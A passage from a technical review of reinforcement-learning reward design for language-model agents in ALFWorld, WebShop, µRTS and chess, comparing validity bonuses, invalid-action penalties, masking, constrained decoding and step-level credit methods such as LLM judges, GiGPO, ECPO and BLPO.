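where $m^*$ is the legal move with the most similar spelling and $d$ is the share of characters that differ, from 0 to 1. If the model writes `Nf6` when the closest legal move is `Ne6`, one character in three is wrong and the reward is about 0.17. The idea is to give the model some guidance even when none of its answers is legal.

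Similar spelling is a weak guide to how close a move is to being legal, though. `Nf6` and `Ne6` send a knight to neighbouring squares, but from any given square, a knight can reach at most one of them in a single move. The reward may therefore teach the model to write plausible moves without teaching it how knights move. Frisoni and colleagues compared models with and without the whole reward, so we can't tell from their results whether the spelling credit adds anything to a simple reward for legal moves.

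After this training, nine of the ten models completed more games without an illegal move, but the models didn't become stronger. Against Stockfish's weakest setting, all ten drew 1 to 8 percentage points more often, but eight won less often. With a draw counted as half a win, the five models chosen for the combined system averaged 63.6%, down from 64.1% before the training. Frisoni and colleagues think the models became more cautious.

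Software that prevented illegal moves during play helped far more. It raised the same five models' average score from 64.1% to 77.1% without any reinforcement learning. Adding the legality training brought the average to 77.5%.

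## Would a penalty or a mask do the same job?

With a penalty for invalid actions, the agent learns much the same thing as with a validity bonus, but it isn't rewarded for prolonging an episode. A mask blocks invalid actions before the agent can choose them, so the agent never wastes a step on one. But the agent then learns little about which actions are possible, and it usually still needs the mask after training.

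### Masking one action out of four

Suppose the agent in the cloth task is at the sink and gives four commands the same logit, so each has a probability of 0.25. One of them, `put cloth 1 in/on cabinet 1`, is invalid there. A mask replaces its logit with a huge negative number, such as −100 million, before the softmax. The probability of that command falls to practically zero, and the other three rise to a third each. In general, the masked policy is

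$$
\pi'(a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{A}(s)}\pi(c)} & \text{if } a\in\mathcal{A}(s)\\ 0 & \text{if } a\notin\mathcal{A}(s)\end{cases}
$$

so the valid actions keep their odds relative to one another.

The mask also changes what the policy learns. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows this with four abstract actions, and the table applies its numbers to the cloth task. The agent has picked `go to cabinet 1` and received a reward of 1. Each update is the direction in which training pushes that action's logit.

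| Command | Probability | Update | Probability with mask | Update with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `go to cabinet 1` | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| `go to countertop 1` | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| `inventory` | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| `put cloth 1 in/on cabinet 1` | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With the mask, the invalid command's logit gets no update. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting gradient is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. If someone later removes the mask, the agent can choose the invalid command again, with a probability that depends on whatever logit the command has.

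A penalty leaves all four commands available. If the invalid one gets a reward of -0.1 and the others get 0, the exact gradient is about -0.019 for the invalid command's logit and about +0.006 for each of the others. It takes many such updates to make the invalid command rare, but the policy stores what it learns in its parameters.

Masking also removes the trap in which a common but useless action crowds out the best one, because no invalid actions are left to pull the average reward down. In the earlier example with a dominant `inventory`, the best action now starts at 1.7% instead of 1%, and `inventory` at 98.3%. Even with a validity bonus of 0.1, `inventory` earns slightly less than average, so its logit falls from the first update. The bonus also becomes pointless, since every available action earns at least 0.1. A penalty leaves the trap in place, because `inventory` still earns more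 than the invalid actions, which lose points.

Even with the mask, success is uncommon. In this example, the mask raises the chance that a group of eight contains the best action from about 8% to 13%.

### Penalties and masks in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. Their agent had to send a worker to harvest resources and return them to base. It earned 1 point for each harvest and 1 for each return, in games of at most 200 steps. The agent was a small neural network trained from scratch for 500,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second model to predict future reward.

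For each action, the agent picked a square on the map and then an order for the unit on it. Usually only two squares held a unit it could command, so a random choice of square was valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map. Huang and Ontañón tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per invalid action. They also tried a mask that restricted which unit and which attack target the agent could choose. The table gives average points per game at the end of training, over four runs.

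| Map | Best of the four penalties | Mask | Trained with mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, the agents with penalties struggled to find a first reward. On the 10×10 map they took about 8,000 to 17,000 steps, compared with about 250 for the agents with a mask. The penalized agents did find a reward at every penalty size, so their larger failure was learning so little from it afterwards.

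Agents did learn from the penalties to avoid invalid choices. With no penalty, agents on the three larger maps chose an invalid unit more than 185 times per game. With a penalty they almost never did, except in one setting, but they still harvested almost nothing. One possible order is to do nothing, which probably gave them a way to avoid losing points. The largest penalty gave the worst results, and Huang and Ontañón think it discouraged exploration.

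The agents whose mask was removed after training made about 80 to 165 invalid choices per game. They still earned far more than the agents trained with penalties on every map except the smallest, where a penalty of 0.01 did better. They had learned how to harvest during masked training, but not which squares to avoid.

These results are a poor guide to the size of the difference for a language model. An untrained network on the largest map picks an invalid unit more than 99% of the time, but a language model has already learned that people open drawers and pick up cloths. Even the healthy 1.7B agent in Wang's Dark Room study issued mostly valid commands without a mask.

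### Penalties for language-model agents

A common ALFWorld setup, used in Wang's study, gives a reward of 10 for success, 0 for failure and −0.1 for each invalid action. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes success rewards of 1 and 10 as typical for agents. The penalty is therefore small, since fifty invalid actions subtract 5 points, half the reward for one success.

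Like Zhai and colleagues, *GTR* gives 50 points for a success and deducts 1 point for each inadmissible command. That penalty is 2% of the reward for a success, compared with 1% in the common setup. Under GRPO, the size of the penalty matters little in groups where every attempt fails, for the same reason that the size of a bonus matters little there.

Zhai and colleagues listed the admissible commands in the prompt. If the model's output had no recognizable action, their software executed a random admissible one so that training could continue. Taken literally, this rule makes gibberish safer than a clear but inadmissible command, because the penalty applies to the executed action and the random one is always admissible.

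Two example runs in *GTR* show behavior that such penalties can fail to prevent. In one, an ALFWorld agent trained with Zhai and colleagues' method had to put a keychain in a safe, and eight of its first ten commands were `look`. The penalty doesn't discourage this, since `look` is valid and incurs no penalty. The penalty may even have encouraged it, if the agent's other attempts were often invalid.

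The second run comes from a card game in which the agent builds a formula that equals 24. The agent also loses 1 point for each illegal choice, but it made seven in a row. *GTR* attributes both failures to a collapse in the agent's reasoning, which became repetitive and no longer responded to what was on the screen. Training the agent to imitate corrected reasoning, as well as training it on the reward, raised its success rate in the card game from 2.5% to 17.5%.

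### A direct test of the penalty

The runs described so far don't isolate the penalty's effect on a language-model agent. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) does, by training the same agent with and without a penalty. Instead of playing a text game, a Qwen2.5-7B model receives a stream of questions in areas such as mathematics, code and medicine, and decides how to handle each one. It can answer directly, run a short round of extra training on related material, set material aside for later training, or load the result of an earlier round. It can take at most six actions per question.

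Some actions are invalid, such as loading a training result that doesn't exist. The environment rejects these with an error message and leaves everything else unchanged. Each rejected action adds 0.5 to a penalty score, which can't exceed 2, and the training program multiplies the score by a weight of 0.15. An attempt loses 0.075 for each rejected action, up to 0.3, compared with the 1 it earns for a correct answer.

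| Penalty weight | Utility | Attempts that used all six actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.467 ± 0.027 | 21.2% ± 0.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.510 ± 0.012 | 13.3% ± 2.1 |

*Utility* is the share of questions answered correctly, and the ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs. The drop in exhausted budgets is large compared with the variation between runs. Utility also improved, but that gain is less certain. Lu and Kankanhalli subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the penalty kept the size they chose.

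The effect should have the same direction in text games, but probably a different size. As in Lu and Kankanhalli's environment, an invalid command in ALFWorld uses up a step and changes nothing. But a wasted step is a sixth of the budget in their environment and only a fiftieth in ALFWorld. Their agent can also finish any question with one valid action, by answering directly, while an ALFWorld agent needs a long sequence of valid actions.

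Changes to imitation training can produce gains similar to those from a penalty. Before reinforcement learning, Lu and Kankanhalli's model imitates demonstrations that contain both reasoning and actions. Giving action tokens four times the weight of reasoning tokens in this stage, instead of equal weight, raised final utility from 0.464 to 0.510 and cut the share of malformed actions from 4.1% to 1.7%. Both versions then trained with the same penalty, so imitation training and a penalty can complement each other.

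### Masking a command of many tokens

Masking is simple when the policy gives each action one logit. A language model instead gives logits to tokens and writes a command as a sequence of tokens, so `put cloth 1 in/on cabinet 1` has no single logit to mask.

Even µRTS has a mild form of this problem. The 24×24 map has about 3 billion combinations of unit, order and target, so the network chooses each part separately. The mask covered only two of these parts, so a valid worker could still receive an impossible order.

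*Constrained decoding* applies a mask at every token, blocking any continuation that doesn't lead to a command on the list. The resulting command is always valid, but the relative odds of valid commands can change a great deal. Suppose the model at the sink would write four commands with the probabilities in the second column below.

| Command | Model's own probability | Constrained decoding | Scoring whole commands |
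|---|---|---|---|
| `put cloth 1 in/on cabinet 1` (invalid) | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| `put cloth 1 in/on sinkbasin 1` | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| `go to cabinet 1` | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| `inventory` | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The model starts with `put` 60% of the time, which constrained decoding allows because one valid command starts that way. When the model reaches the container's name, the only valid option is `sinkbasin`. The agent therefore puts the cloth back in the sink 60% of the time, although the model would rarely have chosen that without the constraint.

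Scoring each listed command avoids the distortion. Software calculates the model's probability of writing each complete command, divides each probability by their sum, and samples from the result. This is exactly the mask from the four-action example. Scoring takes more computation. The kitchen state that Zhai and colleagues print would need 49 scores per step, although the model has to process the prompt only once. Scoring also misses any probability that the model puts on other wordings, such as `go to the cabinet`. Neither scoring nor constrained decoding can list every query for WebShop's search box, though constrained decoding could enforce the form `search[...]`.

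Reasoning makes both methods less useful, because it often determines the command before the model starts writing it. Zhai and colleagues measured the log-probabilities of their model's outputs in ALFWorld. The reasoning averaged −20.3 and the command averaged −0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 67%. If the reasoning ends with a decision to put the cloth in the cabinet, a mask that blocks that command can only force one that doesn't match the reasoning. Listing the valid actions in the prompt makes them available during the reasoning, but doesn't guarantee a valid choice.

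The training program must also use the same masked probabilities for its updates as for sampling. Huang and Ontañón tested agents that sampled from the masked policy but calculated updates from the unmasked one. These agents still scored well, but their policies changed much more sharply between updates. On the largest map, they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking. This mistake is easy to make with language models, because training programs often recompute the probabilities of the text after sampling it, as Cheng and colleagues do, and the second calculation may leave out the mask.

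### Letting software choose some of the actions

A training program can also use the list to help the agent explore. In *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games*, software replaced the agent's choice with a random valid action on 30% of training steps. On the other steps, the agent composed its own command, which could be invalid. During testing, it composed every command itself, without a list.

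The agent was a network with fewer than 2 million parameters, trained on games from Jericho. It averaged 46.3 points in *Zork1*, versus 35.0 for the best earlier agent in the comparison. Without the random valid actions, it scored zero in *Zork1* and two other games. With a random valid action at every step, training became unstable because the agent never got to build on what it had learned.

The same study used a full mask during training and no mask in the test. Scores fell in three of the five games, including *Zork1*, and rose in the other two. The scores probably fell because an agent trained with a mask never sees the game's reply to an invalid command, so its first mistake in the test puts it in a situation it has never had to recover from. Mixing valid actions with the agent's own attempts during training avoids this problem.

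The agent also learned from the list through an extra training objective, which was to predict which command templates and objects were valid. Strengthening this objective raised the *Zork1* score from 0 to 18.3, even without random valid actions. So the list can provide training labels without a reward for validity.

Random valid actions would be harder to use with GRPO. The method assumes that the policy produced the actions it learns from, and a command picked at random comes with no reasoning to reinforce. A training program could execute the command and leave it out of the update, but whether the attempt succeeded would still depend partly on luck. Many valid commands would also disrupt the attempt by sending the agent to another part of the room.

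### What the agent needs after training

| Method | What the policy learns about validity | Check needed in training | List needed in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity bonus | to prefer accepted commands, possibly by repeating safe ones | the command it issued | no |
| Invalid-action penalty | to avoid rejected commands, possibly by trying less | the command it issued | no |
| Mask | very little | every possible command | usually |
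| Some random valid actions | what valid actions lead to, and how its own mistakes turn out | every possible command | no |

The third column matters when listing the valid actions takes a lot of computation. To grade one command in Jericho, software can execute it and check whether the game world changed. A mask requires the complete list of valid commands, which can take thousands of trial commands to build at each step, both during training and afterward.

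If a fast and accurate list of valid actions will be available when the agent is used, blocking invalid actions is hard to beat, as Frisoni and colleagues found with their chess models. Without such a list, the agent has to learn which actions are valid. For whole episodes, a small penalty for invalid actions is then simpler than partial credit for valid ones, because the agent earns nothing by looping through valid actions.

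Masks can also keep an agent from discovering hidden facts. If a mask removes `open chest` whenever the chest is locked, the agent never sees the action fail, so it may never learn to look for a key. A penalty still lets the agent try the chest and find that it is locked.

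## Can the credit reflect whether a valid action helped?

Bonuses, penalties and masks depend on whether an action is possible, so they don't distinguish useful actions from pointless ones. For example, an ALFWorld agent looking for a mug gets the validity bonus for opening the cabinet that holds it, but also for examining an empty cabinet a second time, because ALFWorld accepts both commands.

Researchers have tried three ways to credit a valid action for helping that don't require an expert's action for comparison or a chess engine. A designer can write rules that grade the action by its effect, a language model can judge it, or the training program can infer its worth from how well attempts went afterwards.

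### Grading an action by its effect

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Replan for Error Recovery*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters that looks at images and directs a simulated robot arm. The model can `pick` up an object, `place` it, send the arm `home` so that it no longer blocks the view, or declare the task `done`. In one task, it has to put a Rubik's cube in a wooden box and a knife in a steamer. A program written for that task scores every state:

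$$
q(s)=\text{progress}(s)-\text{penalty}(s).
$$

Each object in the right container adds 1, and holding one of the two objects adds 0.5. An object in the wrong container costs 1, and holding an irrelevant object costs 0.5. A `pick` or `place` that leads from state $s$ to $s'$ then earns

$$
r=r_{\text{exec}}+q(s')-q(s),
$$

where $r_{\text{exec}}$ is positive for a valid action and negative for an invalid one. Picking up the knife earns this validity term plus 0.5. Picking up a candlestick is just as valid but earns 0.5 less than the validity term.

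The model also receives a reward for locating objects accurately and one for the outcome of the whole attempt. The outcome reward is the same for every action in an attempt, so a bad move in a good attempt can still end up with a positive advantage. Wang, Fan and colleagues therefore put limits on the advantage $A$ of each `pick` and `place`:

$$
\tilde A=\begin{cases}\min(A,-0.02) & \text{if the move is invalid}\\ \min(A,-0.01) & \text{if it is valid but } q \text{ does not rise}\\ \max(A,\,0.02) & \text{if it is valid and } q \text{ rises}\end{cases}
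$$

These limits are tiny compared with ordinary advantages, but they guarantee the right sign. The program applies them after dividing by the standard deviation, so the division doesn't rescale them.

The tests used 1,503 starting situations, a third of which began with an error to correct. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Task completed | Completed without errors | Initial error corrected |
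|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 18.96 | 10.64 | 42.52 |
| Full method | 34.14 | 20.89 | 65.47 |
| Without the limits on advantages | 27.21 | 10.64 | 52.89 |
| Without the action reward | 36.53 | 10.05 | 57.69 |
| Without the penalty in $q$ | 32.01 | 2.80 | 57.09 |

The model trained without the action reward completed slightly more tasks than the full version, but only half as many without errors. So the action reward mainly taught the model to avoid errors. The model trained with credit for progress but no penalty for damage had the lowest error-free rate, well below that of the model with no action reward.

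This kind of grading needs a program that can measure progress in each task, and it handles searching badly. If the agent opens an empty cabinet while looking for a mug, no object has moved closer to its goal, so $q$ doesn't rise and the step gets a negative advantage, even though ruling out a cabinet is useful. Wang, Fan and colleagues avoid this problem for `home` by rewarding the action for the number of objects that come into view. In ALFWorld, most of the early steps in a task would need a similar exception.

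### Charging for steps that reveal nothing

Dupty and colleagues grade steps by the information they produce. If $o_1,\dots,o_t$ are the observations so far in an episode, the step that produces $o_{t+1}$ earns

$$
r=\begin{cases}-c & \text{if } o_{t+1}\in\{o_1,\dots,o_t\}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

with $c$ set to 1/40 of the success reward. The program compares the texts exactly and needs no list of valid actions.

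Opening a closed cabinet for the first time normally produces a new description, so it incurs no penalty even if the cabinet is empty. Going back to look at it again incurs a penalty of $c$. The first "Nothing happens." in an episode is also new, so it isn't penalized, but every later one incurs $c$, whichever command caused it. The rule thus also penalizes invalid actions, except for the first in each episode.

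To isolate the penalty's effect, Dupty and colleagues used PPO to train two Qwen2.5-1.5B agents on ALFWorld, one with the penalty and one without. They trained each agent once, for 100 updates.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar rooms | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success, new rooms | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Steps that repeat an observation, familiar rooms | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Target object found, familiar rooms | 76.6% | 87.5% |
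| Admissible actions, familiar rooms | 68.0% | 82.4% |

The agent learned to issue more admissible commands even though no reward directly measured admissibility. Both agents' prompts listed the admissible actions, yet the agent without the penalty chose actions that weren't on the list almost a third of the time.

With a penalty of 1/10 of the success reward, training became unstable, and with 1/100 the agent did no better than without a penalty. This dependence on penalty size differs from GRPO's behaviour in all-fail groups, probably because PPO doesn't divide by the spread of rewards in a small group.

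A repeated observation doesn't always mean a wasted step. An agent that passed a closed fridge while searching will read the same text when it comes back to cool the mug, and it is penalized for a trip that the task requires. Conversely, an agent can wander for a long time without repeating an observation. After full training, repeated observations made up 27% of the steps in the penalized agent's failed episodes, compared with 72% for an agent trained with Feng and colleagues' same-state comparisons. The penalty had largely replaced looping with unsuccessful exploration, which is still an improvement.

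### Asking a language model to judge

*TRIAGE* (2026) leaves the grading to a second language model, Qwen3-8B. The judge reads each step along with up to five steps before it and five after it, but isn't told whether the attempt succeeded. It then picks one of four labels:

- *Decisive* steps complete a necessary part of the task, such as taking the mug.
- *Exploration* reveals something relevant for the first time, such as the contents of a cabinet.
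- *No progress* covers harmless steps that change nothing of importance.
- *Regression* covers steps that do damage or repeat an inspection without learning anything.

Opening the right cabinet therefore counts as exploration, and inspecting the empty one again counts as regression. Each label has a fixed value $c$, which the training program adds to the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt:

$$
A_{\text{step}}=A_{\text{attempt}}+\lambda c .
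$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2 in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the result for a group of four attempts, before a final rescaling across the batch.

| Label | $c$ | In the only success | In a failure beside it | When all four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 1 | +1.93 | −0.38 | +0.20 |
| Exploration | 0.5 | +1.83 | −0.48 | +0.10 |
| No progress | −0.1 | +1.71 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| Regression | −0.5 | +1.63 | −0.68 | −0.10 |

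The labels rarely change the sign of an advantage in a group with mixed results. A regression in a successful attempt still gets +1.63, only slightly less than a decisive step. The labels matter most when all attempts fail, because they then supply the entire signal. Their values stay small even then, because the program adds them after GRPO's division.

*TRIAGE* tested several versions on Qwen2.5-7B. The figures are average success rates over ten runs, with standard deviations of about 2 to 3 points.

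| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 79.6% | 70.1% |
| Judge gives a score from −1 to 1 | 84.8% | 72.1% |
| Labels, no charge for regression | 81.4% | 73.1% |
| Labels, no credit for exploration | 85.8% | 75.5% |
| All four labels | 87.5% | 77.2% |
| All four labels, judge answers without reasoning | 76.8% | 65.4% |

The penalty for regression contributed the most. Without it, the agent scored less than 2 points higher on ALFWorld than with plain GRPO. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gained more from the full method, rising from 45.2% to 56.4% on ALFWorld and from 37.5% to 55.9% on WebShop.

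The last row shows how much depends on the judge. Two people labelled 135 steps from 18 attempts by hand to measure the judge's errors, and they agreed on 88.1% of the steps. *TRIAGE* reports the judge's accuracy as F1, which is high only if the judge finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. For regressions in successful attempts, F1 was 86.1% when the judge reasoned first and 29.2% when it didn't. A judge four times as large reached only 35.9% without reasoning. Regressions in failed attempts were much easier to find, with an F1 of 81.1% even without reasoning. So without reasoning, the judge mostly missed mistakes from which the agent later recovered, which a reward for success does not penalise either.

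Even the reasoning judge scored only 65.1% on decisive steps in successful attempts. But mistaking a decisive step for exploration does little harm, because the two labels differ by only 0.1 in the final advantage. The error rates are rough estimates for the environments discussed here, since only three of the 18 attempts came from ALFWorld and three from WebShop.

A short calculation in *TRIAGE* gives the condition for labels to help. Let $\delta$ be the difference between a step's true advantage and the advantage of the whole attempt. Adding $\lambda c$ changes the average squared error by

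$$
\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]-2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,\delta).
$$

The error falls if $\lambda$ is less than $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,\delta)/\mathbb{E}[c^2]$. If the labels are unrelated to the missing credit, the covariance is zero and the labels add noise at any weight.

A judge that is too generous to all actions is less of a problem. He et al. compared two judges for their web agent. One gave an average reward of about 0.5 and the other more than 0.7, yet the agents trained with them did almost equally well. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels leniency that applies equally to all actions but can't correct for a judge that overlooks one kind of mistake.

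### Inferring credit from success alone

GiGPO, Feng and colleagues' method of comparing actions taken from the same state, uses neither rules about progress nor a judge. If a visit to state $s$ led to a discounted return $G$, the action taken there gets

$$
A_{\text{same}}=\frac{G-\mu_s}{\sigma_s+\epsilon},\qquad A_{\text{step}}=A_{\text{attempt}}+\omega A_{\text{same}},
$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns from $s$, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the comparison.

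Suppose two attempts reach the same state, in front of the cabinet that holds the mug. One opens it and finishes the task four steps later. The other first inspects an empty cabinet again and finishes after five. With a success reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the returns are 0.81 and 0.77, so the two actions get credits of +1 and −1. Training discourages the pointless inspection even though both attempts succeeded.

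In *TRIAGE*'s runs on Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO did as well as the judge's labels on ALFWorld (87.8%) and about 3 points worse on WebShop (74.3%). It didn't suit a third task, answering questions with a search engine, because each state contained retrieved documents and so almost never occurred twice.

The comparison can also reward luck. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a state reached in eight attempts. Seven took action A, and six of those succeeded. One took action B and also succeeded. Without discounting, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Action A therefore averages −0.05 and action B +0.38, so training shifts probability towards B because of a single attempt.

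Such lopsided comparisons became more common as the policy improved and chose the same actions more often. The share of states where the agent had tried at least one action repeatedly, and might have tried others only once, rose from 9% to 28% during training.

Li and colleagues' remedy, ECPO, has two parts. The first averages the returns for each action and pulls averages based on few visits towards the mean for the state. For an action with $n$ visits and average return $\bar G$, the adjusted value is

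$$
\tilde\mu=\frac{n\bar G+\kappa\mu_s}{n+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=2 .
$$

ECPO then turns these values into advantages by subtracting $\mu_s$ and dividing by their spread. The second part multiplies the result by a weight between 0 and 1, which is close to

$$
\frac{B}{B+W}
$$

when a state has many visits. $B$ is the variance in returns between different actions, and $W$ is the variance among attempts that took the same action. The weight is small when the choice of action explains little of what happened later.

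| Average advantage | Action A, 6 of 7 succeeded | Action B, 1 of 1 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | −0.05 | +0.38 |
| ECPO, first part only | −0.45 | +1.34 |
| ECPO, both parts | −0.01 | +0.03 |

In this example, the first part makes matters worse by itself. It brings the two values closer together, but dividing by their spread stretches them apart again, much as GRPO cancels the size of a small bonus. The weight, about 0.02 here, does the useful work. (Li and colleagues set a minimum weight of 0.5 for some states, which would leave much more of the error in place.)

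In training, however, both parts helped. GiGPO solved 87.5% of ALFWorld tasks with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding the first part alone raised this to 89.8%, adding the weight alone raised it to 89.6%, and adding both raised it to 92.7%. But success on tasks with two objects fell from 91.7% to 81.7%, so the correction can also remove useful credit. Sampling ten attempts per group instead of eight narrowed the gap between the methods but didn't close it, with GiGPO reaching 90.6% and ECPO 94.5%.

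The first part may help because it gives every visit with the same action the same credit. In GiGPO, one visit with action A gets −2.65 while the others get +0.38, only because of what happened later. When *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) removed only this kind of averaging from its method, WebShop success fell from 74.02% to 66.21%.

Chen and colleagues also found that same-state comparisons gave some useful steps negative credit. Examples include picking up the remote control required by an ALFWorld task, and choosing the requested blanket size in a WebShop attempt that later failed for other reasons. With only a few attempts at each task, a later mistake can easily outweigh a good step.

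BLPO corrects this using data from other tasks. Hand-written rules map each situation to a stage of progress $z$ and each action to a function $u$. For example, taking a remote control and taking a CD both become "acquire the target object". BLPO records how much better or worse each attempt did than others from the same concrete state, then averages these differences for each pair of stage and function. It keeps the averages between updates, gradually discounting old data, and gives less weight to averages based on little data. With this extra credit, both misjudged steps had a positive step advantage.

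The next table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Credit | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-state credit plus credit from all tasks | 94.01% | 91.54% | 74.02% |
| Same-state credit only | 92.25% | 83.53% | 68.49% |
| Same-state credit plus credit from the same task only | 87.63% | 81.97% | 66.99% |

Reusing experience only from the same task was worse than reusing none, probably because there was too little data to estimate the extra credit. Late in training, experience from all tasks supplied credit for 52.1% of ALFWorld decisions where the same-state comparison gave none.

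BLPO does not infer credit from success alone, since someone has to write the rules that define stages and functions. Those rules only determine which steps are comparable. A step's value still depends on how the attempts ended, whereas Wang, Fan and colleagues' program sets each step's value directly.

### Does a reward for success already punish useless steps?

The usual argument for grading steps is that rewarding success reinforces every action in a successful attempt, including the bad ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* that the same bad actions also occur in failed attempts, usually more often, and that GRPO punishes them there.

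Suppose an attempt fails with probability $p$ if the agent avoids a certain mistake and $p+r$ if it makes it. The agent makes the mistake with probability $q$, so it succeeds overall with probability $1-p-qr$. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the average advantage of an attempt with the mistake is

$$
(1-p-r)-(1-p-qr)=-r(1-q).
$$

Multiplying by how often the mistake occurs gives the total push on it, $-qr(1-q)$. This is negative whenever the mistake raises the risk of failure and the agent doesn't always make it, so a reward for success discourages such mistakes on average.

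The result is less informative about actions that are merely useless. If the agent has plenty of steps left, inspecting an empty cabinet again barely changes its chance of success, so $r$ and the push are both close to zero. The formula also describes an average over many attempts, and a single group can stray far from it, as the lucky action B shows. It also assumes that the mistake is not more common in attempts that were going well anyway. Liu, Wu and colleagues checked this for repeated actions and found that they were more frequent in failures.

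Yet repetition persisted when Liu, Wu and colleagues trained an agent in ALFWorld, and the agent even became more consistent about some of it. They attribute this to shared features, which cause a reward for one action to raise the probability of similar actions too. ALFWorld is prone to this because its prompts change little from one step to the next. When they updated a model on one prompt-action pair, the probabilities of similar pairs also shifted.

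They model this spillover as a constant push $c$ towards the mistake. The correction, $qr(1-q)$, is strongest when the agent makes the mistake half the time. With $r = 0.1$ and $c = 0.02$, a mistake that starts out rare settles at a probability of about 28%. One that starts above about 72% keeps becoming more likely, because the correction is weaker than the spillover. This is a reason to begin reinforcement learning with a policy that rarely makes the mistake, such as one trained by imitation.

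Liu, Wu and colleagues address this by also training the agent to classify actions as good or bad, so that it represents them differently. They also collect the model's common mistakes and warn against them in the prompt. Averaged over three ALFWorld test sets, the method raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 80.8% to 86.5% with GRPO and from 87.0% to 90.1% with GiGPO. On ScienceWorld, it raised GRPO from 49.0% to 54.5% and GiGPO from 53.4% to 57.8%.

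Step grades are still useful, since GiGPO alone improved on GRPO about as much as the new method did, and combining the two worked best. The classifier also needs labels for training. Liu, Wu and colleagues label an action as bad if the current observation turns up again later, and they use another language model, DeepSeek V3, to identify good actions. These labels resemble the signals that Dupty and colleagues and *TRIAGE* use as rewards. The disagreement is mainly about why step grades help. Liu, Wu and colleagues accept that a larger penalty can overcome the spillover, which would also explain why the penalty for regression mattered so much in *TRIAGE*.

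### Partial credit for a purchase

WebShop's built-in score takes a different approach and grades the result of an episode instead of its steps. Suppose the shopper asked for $n$ attributes and options in total, and the purchase has $m$ of them. Let $p$ be 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it is not. Yao and colleagues' score is then

$$
r=r_{\text{type}}\cdot\frac{m+p}{n+1},
$$

where $r_{\text{type}}$ is 1 for the right kind of product and lower for the wrong kind. For the sneakers that lacked only soft soles, this gives the score of 0.75.

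This score reflects whether valid actions helped, since choosing the right size raises it and clicking the same button twice doesn't. Even so, Chen and colleagues use it only for evaluation. For training, they follow Feng and colleagues in giving a reward of 10 for a fully correct purchase and 0 for anything else. *VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from ECPO's, also reports both measures but uses a corrected attempt for training only if it ends in full success.

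One reason to keep the partial score out of training is that GRPO can reinforce flawed purchases. If four purchases score 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, their advantages are +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67, so training encourages the two partly correct purchases as well as the correct one. If the scores are 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, the two higher-scoring purchases get +1 each even though they failed, which is more than half of what a lone success among four attempts would get. This gives a weak policy something to learn from, but it can also train the policy to produce near misses instead of successes.

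The partial score can also hide large differences in full success. When Chen and colleagues restricted BLPO to experience from the same task, its average score fell only from 87.43 to 87.19, but the share of fully correct purchases fell by 7 points. Reporting both measures shows whether an agent nearly succeeds or fails completely, without making partial success a goal of training.

Training on full success brings back the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. *VH-GPO* handles them with a second, fixed model that acts as a teacher. The teacher takes over from a late state in a failed attempt and tries to finish the task. If it succeeds, the program looks for an early point in the teacher's solution from which the student can finish alone, and confirms this with fresh attempts. The student then learns from the teacher's few corrective steps and from its own successful ending.

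With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the student, the method raised success on ALFWorld from 59.38% under GRPO to 94.79%, and on WebShop from 71.62% to 77.34%. For a 7B student, the extra attempts added less than 3% to the text generated during training. The method needs a teacher that can solve some tasks the student can't, and an environment that can return to a saved state.
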